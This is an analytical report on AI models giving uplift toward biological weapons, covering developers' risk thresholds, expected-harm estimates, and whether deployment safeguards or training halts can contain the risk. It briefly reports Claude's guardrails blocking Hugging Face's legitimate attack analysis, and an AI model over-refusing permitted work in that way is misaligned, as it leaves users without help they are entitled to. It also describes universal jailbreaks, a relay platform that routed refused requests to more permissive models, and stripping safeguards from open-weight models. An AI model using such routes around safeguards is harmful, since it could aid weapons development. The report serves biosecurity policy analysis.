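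Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of Mythos 5.1's chemical and biological risks before release, although it gave outside testers a similar version to test for other dangers. The commentary calls this highly concerning, which seems fair. Outsiders can check a test score if they have the questions, but they need access to the model or the experts' full notes to check an expert's judgement. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so such a review is feasible.

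The model that would help experts most may be one the public never uses. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report describes an internal model that is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" and that the company does not plan to release. A limit on release would not affect such a model.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold in biology

In biology, OpenAI treated its 2025 models ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High rather than Critical. It found that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, but a model that can break into computers may not be able to help design a virus.

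The evidence on Mythos 5 shows how hard it could be to decide whether a model has reached Critical. OpenAI's expert route requires only that a model "enable an expert". The model doesn't have to replace a world-leading specialist or help with every stage of the project, so one like Mythos 5 would come closer to Critical than it does to CB-2. Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 can materially increase an expert team's chances of developing a novel weapon, which could be enough if "enable" includes making success much more likely. But "enable" could also mean making possible what was previously impossible, and nobody has shown that any model does this.

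Mythos 5 would almost certainly not meet the threshold through the autonomous route, which requires a model to complete the whole engineering cycle alone. Its laboratory instructions were superficial until an expert refined them, and it recovered poorly when someone pointed out its mistakes.

OpenAI would also have to decide whether to classify a model as Critical when the evidence is uncertain. Its precautionary decisions on High suggest that it should do so if there were similar grounds for concern. But a finding of Critical would halt further development, so the company would have a much stronger incentive to wait for proof, and the most direct proof would be a working weapon.

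## Which tier would be reached first?

Either tier could be reached first. Company frameworks rank the novice tier below the expert tier, which suggests that models will reach it earlier. Critics reply that experts get useful help from a model before novices can, so novice uplift is a late sign of danger. Both views can be right, because the frameworks rank the thresholds themselves, while the critics compare when each group starts to get useful help.

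The companies' ranking reflects how hard each task is. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it believed that developing novel weapons is "substantially more difficult" than creating known agents. On this view, a model that can help develop novel weapons should arrive later.

The critics argue that models would help trained people before novices, because someone who knows the field can ask precise questions, recognise a bad answer and fill in whatever the model leaves out. People with partial training may have been getting help for years by the time a novice succeeds. A developer that waited for a novice to succeed in a trial could therefore release several models that already help trained people.

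The critics compare a novice and an expert making the same pathogen, which takes the expert less help. But in the frameworks, the expert tier also involves a harder task than the novice tier.

### An invented example

Suppose the help a person needs equals the task's difficulty minus the person's skill. Let the difficulty be 50 for a known agent and 80 for a novel one, and let the skill be 10 for a novice and 45 for an expert. The table shows how much help each person needs and how the results change if one value is different.

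| Person and agent | Original values | Novel agent's difficulty is 90 | Novice's skill is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, known agent | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert, novel agent (expert tier) | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Novice, known agent (novice tier) | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Novice, novel agent | 70 | 80 | 60 |

With the original values, a steadily improving model reaches the expert tier first, at 35. Raising either the novel agent's difficulty to 90 or the novice's skill to 20 reverses the order. In general, the expert tier comes first if the skill gap between the two people (45 − 10 = 35) is larger than the difficulty gap between the two agents (80 − 50 = 30).

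The definitions in use are loose enough to affect which tier is reached first. A "novice" can be a student or a group of biology graduates, and a "novel" agent can be a slightly altered virus or something without precedent. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the order even if they agreed about what each model can do.

The critics' main point holds in all three versions because the expert with a known agent always needs the least help. People between the two extremes also benefit early. Under the original values, a model that offers 20 points of help brings the known agent within reach of everyone with a skill of 30 or more, even though the model has reached neither tier.

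The early signal is therefore uplift for experts working with known agents, which is different from the expert tier. A treaty that used the expert tier as its trigger for early warning might get that warning only after models had reached the novice tier.

### Can a model fill every gap?

The example treats help as a single quantity that can make up for any lack of skill. Laboratory work is the clearest problem with this. Suppose the known agent requires 30 points of knowledge and 20 of hands-on skill, and the novel agent requires 60 and 20. The novice has 5 points of each, and the expert has 25 of knowledge and 20 of hands-on skill. The totals are the same as before, but the expert lacks only knowledge (35 points) for the novel agent, while the novice lacks 25 points of knowledge and 15 of hands-on skill for the known one.

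If written advice can't replace practice, even an excellent chatbot won't enable this novice to make the known agent, so the expert tier is reached first. But if the novice can get the missing 15 points elsewhere, such as by practising for several months or hiring a technician, the model has to supply only 25 points, and the novice tier is reached first. After enough practice, though, the person is arguably no longer a novice. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much practical know-how matters, so it is unclear which case is more realistic.

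The split example is probably too favorable to the expert, because a new agent needs more testing than a known one. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* describes a company that used AI to redesign the shell of a harmless virus to deliver treatments. The article says that manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive steps. Better models can reduce this work indirectly, since a team needs fewer tests if more of its designs function.

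Users also differ in how well they notice a model's errors. If a novice follows so much bad advice that only half of the model's help is useful, the model must offer 80 points of help to provide the 40 that the novice needs. This makes the expert tier more likely to be reached first.

Expertise only partly protects against bad advice from a model, though. In one trial in Anthropic's February report, biologists with doctorates used AI to plan the reconstruction of a difficult virus, and their plans still had an average of 5.6 critical failures. An expert working on a new biological agent would have even less to check the model's advice against.

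A model may also be better at one task than the other. Specialists who tested Claude Opus 4.6 found it good at summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but it was overconfident, invented citations and struggled to tell valuable ideas from implausible ones. Such a model could offer 40 points of help with a known agent, where much of the answer is already published, but only 20 with a novel one. It would then reach the novice tier first, even though the expert needs less help.

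### What has happened so far

For known agents, the evidence fits the critics' view. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 and o4-mini could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were close to helping novices create one. Three months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as High. That delay is much shorter than the critics' argument suggests, but the decision was a precaution, so models may have begun to give novices real help later, or may not do so yet.

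The companies' findings, by contrast, suggest that the novice tier would be reached first. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous biological research, although its newer models can, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. Yet Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic could not rule out that it had reached the novice tier.

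This is weak evidence that novices benefited first, because Anthropic used two different standards. It placed Opus 4 under stronger protections because it was unsure whether the model would help novices, but it judged that the model fell short for skilled users. If it had also asked whether it could rule out help for skilled users, the order might have been different.

Known misuse gives some support to the critics. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people in all five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 were working scientists. One used Claude to prepare a grant application for gain-of-function research on the mosquito-borne virus chikungunya, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. But Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable, and it could not say that the scientists intended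 harm. Novices who asked crude questions would also have been easier to block, and so less likely to appear in the report.

Using expert uplift as an early signal would require a better way to measure it. Experts vary so much in experience that two small groups may not be comparable. One proposed solution is to have each expert complete two similar harmless tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare their two results. Half would use AI for the first task and half for the second, so that practice didn't distort the comparison.

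Such a trial might show that AI lets postdoctoral researchers finish a routine task 40% faster. That would be an early signal, but almost any useful research assistant would produce it, so it makes more sense as a reason to test further than as a trigger for a halt.

### Intermediate warning levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had four levels. The second, Medium, covered this early signal, because a model reached it by meaningfully improving existing experts' ability to create a known threat. The third, High, covered models that enabled people with basic training to create a threat or experts to develop a new one, so OpenAI did not then rank the two against each other. The fourth, Critical, covered models that enabled experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, enabled anyone to create a known one, or completed the whole production cycle of a regulated or new threat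 without human intervention.

OpenAI also explained that a weak new threat belonged at High because creating one was a "leading indicator" of catastrophic new threats, against which defences such as vaccines would be much weaker or absent. In the invented example, a weak novel agent might have a difficulty of 65. An expert would need only 20 points of help to make it, so this warning would come well before either of today's tiers was reached.

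OpenAI removed both warnings from its thresholds in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company "streamlined" its levels to two thresholds that correspond to specific commitments. The change had some logic, because a model at Medium could still be released and developed further, and a warning level that requires no action is easy to ignore. But OpenAI could have kept Medium and attached a modest duty to it, such as more frequent testing.

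Some critics have since proposed adding intermediate levels below the existing thresholds. They worry that a single missing step can keep a model below CB-2 even when it makes several other steps easier. Under the proposal, a developer would set levels in advance for things it can measure, such as how long teams take to finish a plan or how much a specialist has to correct. When a model reached a level, the developer would have to strengthen its protections or explain why it hadn't.

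Anthropic already has a number that could serve this purpose. In the virus planning trial, it treated an average of at least 1.8 critical failures per plan as grounds for ruling out serious concern, and the actual average was 5.6. A developer could add a warning level at, say, 4 failures, and require an outside review if the average fell that low, before it reached 1.8. The choice of 4 would be somewhat arbitrary, but everyone would know it before seeing the results.

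Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, makes a related case for pairing warning signs with actions in advance. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), he recalls a 2023 alert about H5N1 bird flu, which had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency, a trigger that protected against overreaction as well as delay. The team compared data from nearby emergency rooms with data from previous years, found no unexpected rise in cases, and did not alert the president.

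In October 2026, Panjabi proposed three signs for AI, each with a response:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. This calls for independent evaluators to test models before release.
- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated genetic sequence from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. This calls for watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems.
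- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. This calls for wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and of users of machines that make DNA on site.

These signs are more direct evidence of real danger than a model's answer to a difficult question. However, the first and third concern people with little expertise or practice, so by the critics' reasoning they could appear late. Most of the responses also have to be in place before the signs appear. For instance, a supplier can't reliably recognise an AI-generated sequence without the tracing tools that the sign is supposed to prompt. "Substantially reduces" is also much vaguer than sustained spread between people. None of the responses restricts training, so a treaty could adopt all three signs as warnings and still need a separate trigger for a halt.

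### Forecasts and results

Forecasters have underestimated how soon AI would acquire knowledge of biology and overestimated how soon novices could use it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% under possible advances in AI, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

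The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that respondents expected AI to take until 2030 to gain certain capabilities that would raise the risk, but some of these arrived within months. OpenAI's o3 had already matched a group of top virologists on a test.

The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made the opposite error about the Active Site laboratory trial, where far fewer novices with AI finished the core tasks than the forecasters had predicted. Together, the two errors suggest that models' knowledge is growing faster than their ability to make up for novices' lack of practice. If that continues, the expert tier is more likely to be reached first than the companies' ranking suggests, at least where experts already have the practical skills they need.

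One forecast, posted online in the second half of 2025, gave median dates for when AI could help experts and novices with known and novel agents. It estimated that AI could already help experts with known agents and would be able to help novices with them in late 2025. Help with novel agents would come in late 2026 for experts and early 2028 for novices. Experts therefore came first for each type of agent, but the novice tier (novices with known agents) came about a year before the expert tier (experts with novel agents). The expert-tier date relied partly on a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which the forecaster considered a very weak guide to biology.

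The date for the novice tier is impossible to check properly, because no public study has settled whether any model has reached it.

Whether a model has reached the expert tier depends on how the tier is defined. The forecaster equated it with Anthropic's March 2025 threshold, which Mythos 5 would probably have crossed by June 2026, a few months earlier than forecast. Under the current wording of CB-2, no developer has publicly reported a model that reaches the tier, and Anthropic judges that even Mythos 5.1 does not.

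## Which tier carries more of the expected harm?

Neither tier clearly carries more of the expected harm. Novice uplift gives far more people access to a dangerous agent, while expert uplift could make each attack much deadlier. The two effects are about the same size on rough estimates. Whether an agent spreads from person to person matters more than whether it is known or novel.

Expected harm is the average number of deaths a year, with unlikely disasters counted in proportion to their probability. A 1% annual chance of an epidemic that kills a million people comes to 10,000 expected deaths a year, even though in most years nobody dies. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from a success. The number of attempts depends on how many people are capable and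 how many of them try, which gives four factors:

expected deaths = capable people × share who try × chance of success × deaths per success

Some of this harm would happen without AI, so only the increase counts against a model.

### An invented comparison

Suppose 10 million people with basic technical training have access to a model at the novice tier, and 10,000 trained people with enough money and equipment have access to a model at the expert tier.

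| | Novice tier | Expert tier | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make an attempt | 10 million | 10,000 | Novice, 1,000 times |
| Share who try each year | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | Expert, 10 times |
| Chance of success added by the model | 1 percentage point | 5 percentage points | Expert, 5 times |
| Deaths per success | 500,000 | 10 million | Expert, 20 times |
| Expected deaths added each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | Equal |

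Novices make one attempt a year and experts make one a century. The novice tier has 1,000 times as many people, but the expert tier has three smaller advantages that also multiply to 1,000 (10 × 5 × 20).

This tie is easy to break, especially by changing the estimate of deaths per success, which has a very wide range. If the novel agent kills 100 million people instead of 10 million, the expert tier carries ten times as much expected harm. If the novices' agent doesn't spread and kills 500, the novice tier adds only 5 expected deaths a year. The share of people who try is also very uncertain, while the number of people with a given education is fairly well known.

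### More attacks or deadlier attacks

OpenAI describes the harm at its High threshold as more frequent attacks and the harm at its Critical threshold as millions of deaths. If a typical attack at High killed 5,000 people and one at Critical killed 5 million, High would need a thousand times as many successful attacks to do the same harm. But some known agents could also kill millions, so attacks at High wouldn't necessarily be smaller.

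The case for the novice tier starts with the number of people in it. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the AI policy research nonprofit GovAI, estimates how many people worldwide could afford the equipment. They include about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

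Novice uplift may also reach people who are more willing to kill indiscriminately. Most terrorist groups have supporters they don't want to infect. According to Righetti, al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which don't spread between people. Someone acting alone has fewer allies to protect, and a few ideologies, such as those of doomsday cults, might make a pandemic attractive.

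The main reason to think the expert tier carries more of the expected harm is that it could produce the very worst outcomes. Several studies of past epidemics imply an average of roughly 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti finds that excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. So more than half of the average comes from a few extreme cases, and a designed agent with no vaccine or test could plausibly cause another. However, the forecasters he surveyed thought human-caused epidemics of this size were far less likely than the historical record implies, perhaps because such a virus would be hard to design.

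Experts may also be more likely to try, since someone who expects a 20% chance of success after three months has more reason to start than someone who expects 1% after a year. An expert's discovery can later help novices. Righetti, for example, considers a lone attacker who waits until scientists find a dangerous new virus and then copies it.

### Contagious agents in both tiers

An agent that doesn't spread can kill only the people the attacker exposes to it. If a novel toxin kills 90% of the people exposed to it and the attacker reaches 1,000 people, 900 die. A known virus that kills only 0.1% of the people it infects would cause a million deaths if it infected a billion.

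Righetti makes a similar comparison. Non-contagious agents would cause more than 1,000 expected deaths a year only if there were more than ten attacks a year with over 100 deaths each, and society would probably improve its defences after the first few. With a contagious agent, raising the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point adds 1,500 expected deaths a year.

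The main exception is anthrax on a military scale. In 1993 the US Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a large release over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Such a release would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the 2001 letters contained, and Righetti thinks a lone attacker couldn't carry it out.

Contagious agents therefore probably account for most of the expected harm in both tiers. A model that helps a novice make ricin could reach High while adding very little to expected deaths. A model that helps a novice recreate smallpox, to which most people no longer have immunity, could add more expected deaths than a model that helps an expert design a new toxin. OpenAI partly allows for this at Critical, where its example is an agent that spreads easily, but High doesn't require the agent to be contagious.

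### The record of attacks

The historical record is only a weak test of these arguments because there are so few cases. According to a count that Righetti cites, terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, including five killed by the 2001 anthrax letters. No terrorist has successfully used a contagious agent.

The people behind the best-known cases were mostly not novices. Bruce Ivins, the main suspect in the anthrax letters, was an anthrax researcher. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist and spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. These cases fit the claim that experts are more likely to try, but a serious attempt is also more likely to be recorded than one that a novice abandons after a month.

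Aum's failure is harder to interpret. The group tried to make and spray botulinum toxin, and some experts think it failed partly because it couldn't keep its equipment sterile. It also failed with anthrax before turning to the nerve gas sarin. Money and scientific training were evidently not enough. A good AI model might have helped Aum find its mistakes, but neither tier covers helping trained people with known agents.

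States have had larger programmes. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. Rhodesia's chemical and biological programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, many more than terrorists have killed with biological agents since. But most states with such weapons have not used them in a large attack, so ability is a poor guide to intention.

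Even the number of attempts depends on the definition. One historian counted 14 cases in the twentieth century in which terrorists were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them the terrorists obtained one (57%). A database of attempts to obtain such weapons lists 26 successes out of 130 (20%). Many attempts also never become public. The United States has had about eight public ricin incidents this century, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use ricin.

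Righetti bases his estimate of how many STEM graduates would try to cause an epidemic partly on a database with about two comparable cases in 30 years. By chance, two cases in 30 years could come from a true rate as low as one every 120 years or as high as one every four. Estimates from his other methods vary much more, from 1 in 50 billion graduates a year, which he treats as a lower bound, to 1 in 10,000, which he considers unreasonably high. He settles on about 1 in 33 million.

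### What Righetti's model implies for each tier

Righetti's model covers epidemics started by individuals or groups of up to five. He splits the chance of success into the chances of making the virus, overcoming practical obstacles such as police detection, and starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He estimates each factor from historical cases, comparisons with other crimes, interviews and surveys.

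In his known-virus scenario, which is close to the novice tier, AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. No laboratory trial has yet shown uplift of that size.

In his new-virus scenario, AI also helps attackers find a virus that could rival COVID-19, and expected deaths rise to 52,000. Novices get the new virus too, so this scenario belongs in the worst cell of the grid, a novice with a novel agent, rather than in the expert tier.

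One can still compare the tiers roughly by applying the known-virus scenario only to STEM graduates and the new-virus scenario only to people with doctorates in laboratory biology. The table shows the product of Righetti's central estimates for each group.

| | STEM graduates, known virus | Biology doctorates, new virus |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an attack | 0.2% → 3.4% | 0.6% → 1.2% |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% → 30% |
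| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million → 10 million |
| Expected deaths added each year | About 16,000 | About 33,000 |

The expected harm from the expert group is higher, but only by a factor of two. If the new virus killed 5 million people instead of 10 million, the expert figure would fall to about 15,000, slightly below the novice figure. The calculation leaves out states and large organisations, so it probably understates the harm from experts. But it also assumes that making a new virus is no harder than making a known one, which raises the expert figure.

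(These figures are higher than Righetti's own totals would suggest. His totals appear to be midpoints of simulations, and the average is well above the midpoint when a few outcomes are extremely bad. Expected harm is an average, so his headline figures are probably too low on his own assumptions.)

Expected harm from novices could also grow quickly if AI made people more willing to try. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the success rate of STEM graduates rises, to about 10%. They stay below 33,000 if only the share who try rises, to one in a million. With both changes, the total exceeds 100,000.

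Six specialists who reviewed the model put more weight on the new virus. Their median estimates were 5,000 expected deaths a year without the AI help, 7,000 in the known-virus scenario and 68,000 in the new-virus scenario. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their estimates are not independent of his, but they still thought that helping novices make influenza would add only 2,000 deaths a year, compared with his 12,000.

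### What surveys can add

The largest survey of specialists, reported in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, is less useful for comparing the tiers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists how 13 hypothetical AI results would change the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

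The median specialist's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That increase of 0.95 percentage points adds 950 expected deaths a year if the epidemic kills 100,000 people, and 95,000 if it kills 10 million. The question doesn't distinguish between epidemics of these sizes, so the answers leave out the death toll, which matters most for comparing the tiers.

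Respondents also disagreed more deeply than the medians show. When the institute asked whether anyone could already identify a virus design capable of causing an epidemic, both specialists and generalists tended to give either a high or a low probability, so a median that falls between the two reflects hardly anyone's view.

Later forecasts have not resolved this, since Parry and colleagues' questions about AI concerned novices in a laboratory. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the 169 participants in an earlier tournament, in 2022, considered biological risks less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but that comparison doesn't separate novices from experts either.

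### Estimating events that have hardly happened

Critics can fairly object that all these figures are judgements about events that have almost never happened. Anterola and colleagues compare biology with hacking, where an analyst who misjudges how often attacks succeed can correct the estimate from reports of real breaches. For sophisticated biological attacks, nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They therefore give no figure for biological risk, although they do for hacking.

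One reply is that governments have to decide anyway. A government that attaches a halt to one tier implicitly judges that tier dangerous enough to justify it. Writing the estimate down lets others see which assumption they reject. Righetti's reviewers, for example, could disagree with him about how many people would try without rejecting his whole model.

Researchers can also measure some of the factors. Education statistics give the number of graduates, laboratory trials show how often novices succeed at harmless versions of the work, and natural epidemics give some idea of severity. For the rest, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends that experts investigate a question, discuss it and then give a best guess with a range. This structured procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence, but researchers can't check the estimates against attacks that haven't happened.

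These replies justify using estimates to find out which factors matter, but not to rank the tiers when the gap between them is about twofold. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a range of 1,200 to 305,000, and many of his inputs are guesses.

### Numerical risk limits

Other industries set numerical limits on risk despite some uncertainty. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the limits for British nuclear plants. A plant's risk is unacceptable if a member of the public has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying from it, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

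These limits would be hard to use as a trigger because Righetti's estimates are so uncertain. Among about 8 billion people, 14,000 expected deaths a year is a risk of roughly 1.8 in a million per person, and 52,000 is 6.5 in a million, so both estimates fall between the two limits. But the range for the new-virus scenario is 4,000 to 985,000 deaths, or about 0.5 to 123 in a million, so its risk could be anywhere from broadly acceptable to unacceptable.

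The nuclear limits may also be the wrong standard. They cap the risk to each person, while a pandemic could kill millions at once and disrupt whole countries. A government might reasonably accept much less risk of such an event than of the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

Koessler and colleagues also argue that a company facing a strict risk limit would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They recommend that regulators and companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

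Anterola and colleagues outline how a measured threshold for the novice tier might eventually work. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and simulations would combine these estimates. The threshold might be met if the overall chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulations. The improvement would have to come from the stages that currently limit attackers, such as obtaining materials and doing the practical work, because better answers to written questions may not change the outcome.

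A threshold based on doubling the chance of success does not limit expected harm, though, because expected harm also depends on how many people would try and how many would die. Governments that wanted thresholds to reflect expected harm would need to add a minimum severity to the novice tier, where most known agents could never kill enough people to matter on this scale.

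## Can deployment safeguards contain novice uplift without a training halt?

Deployment safeguards can probably keep most novices from getting dangerous help from a model that runs only on its developer's servers. They offer almost no protection once a comparable open-weight model is public, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. A training halt wouldn't take that model out of circulation either, so open-weight models weaken the case for a halt as well as the case for safeguards.

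People who would rely on safeguards at the novice tier argue roughly as follows:

1. Novices get uplift only by using a model.
2. The developer controls access to the model, so it can filter requests, vet users and monitor accounts.
3. These controls stop nearly all the novices who want to make a weapon.
4. A limit on release therefore prevents nearly all the harm, and a halt would add a large cost for little benefit.

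Hardly anyone disputes that novices need access to a model to get uplift from it, although that access can be indirect, as when someone publishes instructions that a model helped write. The argument for relying on deployment safeguards instead of a training halt depends on whether developers control access to their models and whether those controls work.

### How the safeguards work

Developers combine several kinds of safeguard:

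- Classifiers are separate programs that read a user's request and the model's answer, and block either one if it looks dangerous.
- Vetted access reserves the riskiest capabilities for people whose identity and work the developer has checked.
- Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, so that the developer can ban users whose individual questions seem harmless.
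- Weight security protects the model's parameters from theft. A thief could run the model without its classifiers, and the developer would see nothing.

Anthropic's filters have become much broader. Its deployment measures for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, narrowly targeted certain tasks in weapons development. Newer models such as Fable 5 restrict "a wide range of dual-use biological research queries", according to CBS News. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic also keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model.

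A broad filter makes it harder to disguise a dangerous question as ordinary science, but it also blocks more legitimate work. Guardrails have already blocked legitimate work in cybersecurity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude, but Claude's guardrails wrongly flagged the work as an attempted attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

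The safeguards work better together than separately. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 dangerous questions, and a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests. If its mistakes were random, a novice who asked each question once would get about one answer. But someone who found a reliable way around the classifier would get all 20, so a classifier's average block rate is a poor measure of how well it stops a determined attacker.

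Monitoring reduces this danger because a novice needs help over a long period. If the developer had a 10% chance each week of noticing and banning a novice's account, the novice would have about a 6% chance of keeping it for six months (0.9^26). This assumes that a banned user can't open another account.

### How well have they performed?

The best independent evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute had found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it tested. A universal jailbreak is a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request.

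Jailbreaks have become harder to find, at least for some models. AISI compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

That is a large improvement, but seven hours is only about one working day. Most novices couldn't match AISI's testers, who are specialists with their own tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of them turning to a custom algorithm when a chatbot refused their requests. However, a novice can use a jailbreak that a specialist shares. Containing novice uplift then depends on how quickly the developer notices and blocks the jailbreak, which the time needed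 to find it doesn't measure.

The 40-fold figure also comes from only two models, both now at least ten months old, and other developers may not have improved as much. AISI found that robustness varies widely and usually depends on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

In real cases, safeguards have made misuse harder but have not ended it. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes two of the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a classifier blocked a May 2026 request for help with a grant application on chikungunya. The user had reached Claude through an intermediary platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and, when Claude refused a request, passed it to models with more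 permissive safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator later regained access under new identities.

In the other case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Classifiers kept the researcher away from Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. The safeguards usefully reduced the quality of the help but did not stop it for weeks.

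A novice might be worse at avoiding detection than these scientists, but buying access through a reseller takes no knowledge of biology. Zhang and colleagues' computer study is also discouraging, because most of its novices reported little difficulty in getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards. (The tasks were stand-ins for dangerous work, so a well-designed classifier might have been right to allow some of the requests.)

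A careful developer's safeguards plausibly stop most novices, but nobody seems to have measured this directly. Active Site's laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers. A third group using the same models with every safeguard in place would show how much of the uplift remains. That result would inform the choice between a release limit and a training halt better than the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak.

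Differences between companies seriously weaken voluntary safeguards. If nine developers block a request and a tenth answers it, a relay platform can send every such request to the tenth. Governments could address this without halting training, by requiring every developer of a sufficiently capable model to meet the same tested standard. But they couldn't enforce that standard on a model that runs on a user's own computer.

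### Open-weight models

The argument for safeguards depends on control that the developer of an open-weight model gives up. The developer can't see what users ask, ban users or add a better classifier later. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to govern such models, notes that nobody can recall one after its release.

A team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of leading closed models. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said that removing safeguards from the open-weight models is "pretty trivial and low-cost" and that many capable actors could do it. She also stressed that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack.

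Open-weight models may not yet be comparable to the best closed models. The Chinese company Moonshot claims that its open-weight model Kimi K3 outperforms some leading closed models at certain tasks, but concedes that it still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. With such a gap, safeguards on closed models can protect the public from a given level of uplift only until open-weight models reach it. If a closed model reaches the novice tier in January and open-weight models are six months behind, even perfect safeguards on the closed model would provide that protection only until July.

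This may already have happened at the level where companies first took precautions. If RAND is right about current open-weight models, anyone can now download one at least as capable as the models that, in mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI first treated as possibly at the novice tier. The laboratory trial found no large benefit from models of that generation, so the damage may be small so far. But if a later generation does give novices substantial help, safeguards on closed models will only delay the spread of that help.

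Developers could try to build safeguards into the model itself. One method is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as some developers of biological design tools have done with pathogens' genetic sequences. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people undo such safeguards. Guerra thinks it is unclear whether anyone will ever make a model that fully resists tampering.

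Few developers test for the problem. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family was tested with all four approaches the paper recommends for such models, and most were tested with none.

### Would a halt do any better?

A halt would not stop people from using any model that is already public. The table compares a halt with safeguards on closed models and with a ban on publishing the parameters of models that reach the novice tier.

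| Source of uplift | Safeguards on closed models | Ban on publishing parameters | Training halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model already at the novice tier | Reduce misuse | No effect | No effect |
| An open-weight model already public | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A more capable open-weight model in future | No effect | Prevents its release, if all developers comply | Prevents its training, if all developers comply |
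| Theft of a more capable closed model in future | Weight security makes theft harder | No effect | Prevents its training, if all developers comply |

Governments would therefore need safeguards with or without a halt. A halt would add protection against future models. For open-weight models, a ban on publishing model weights could provide much the same protection while still letting developers train better models and offer them through their own servers.

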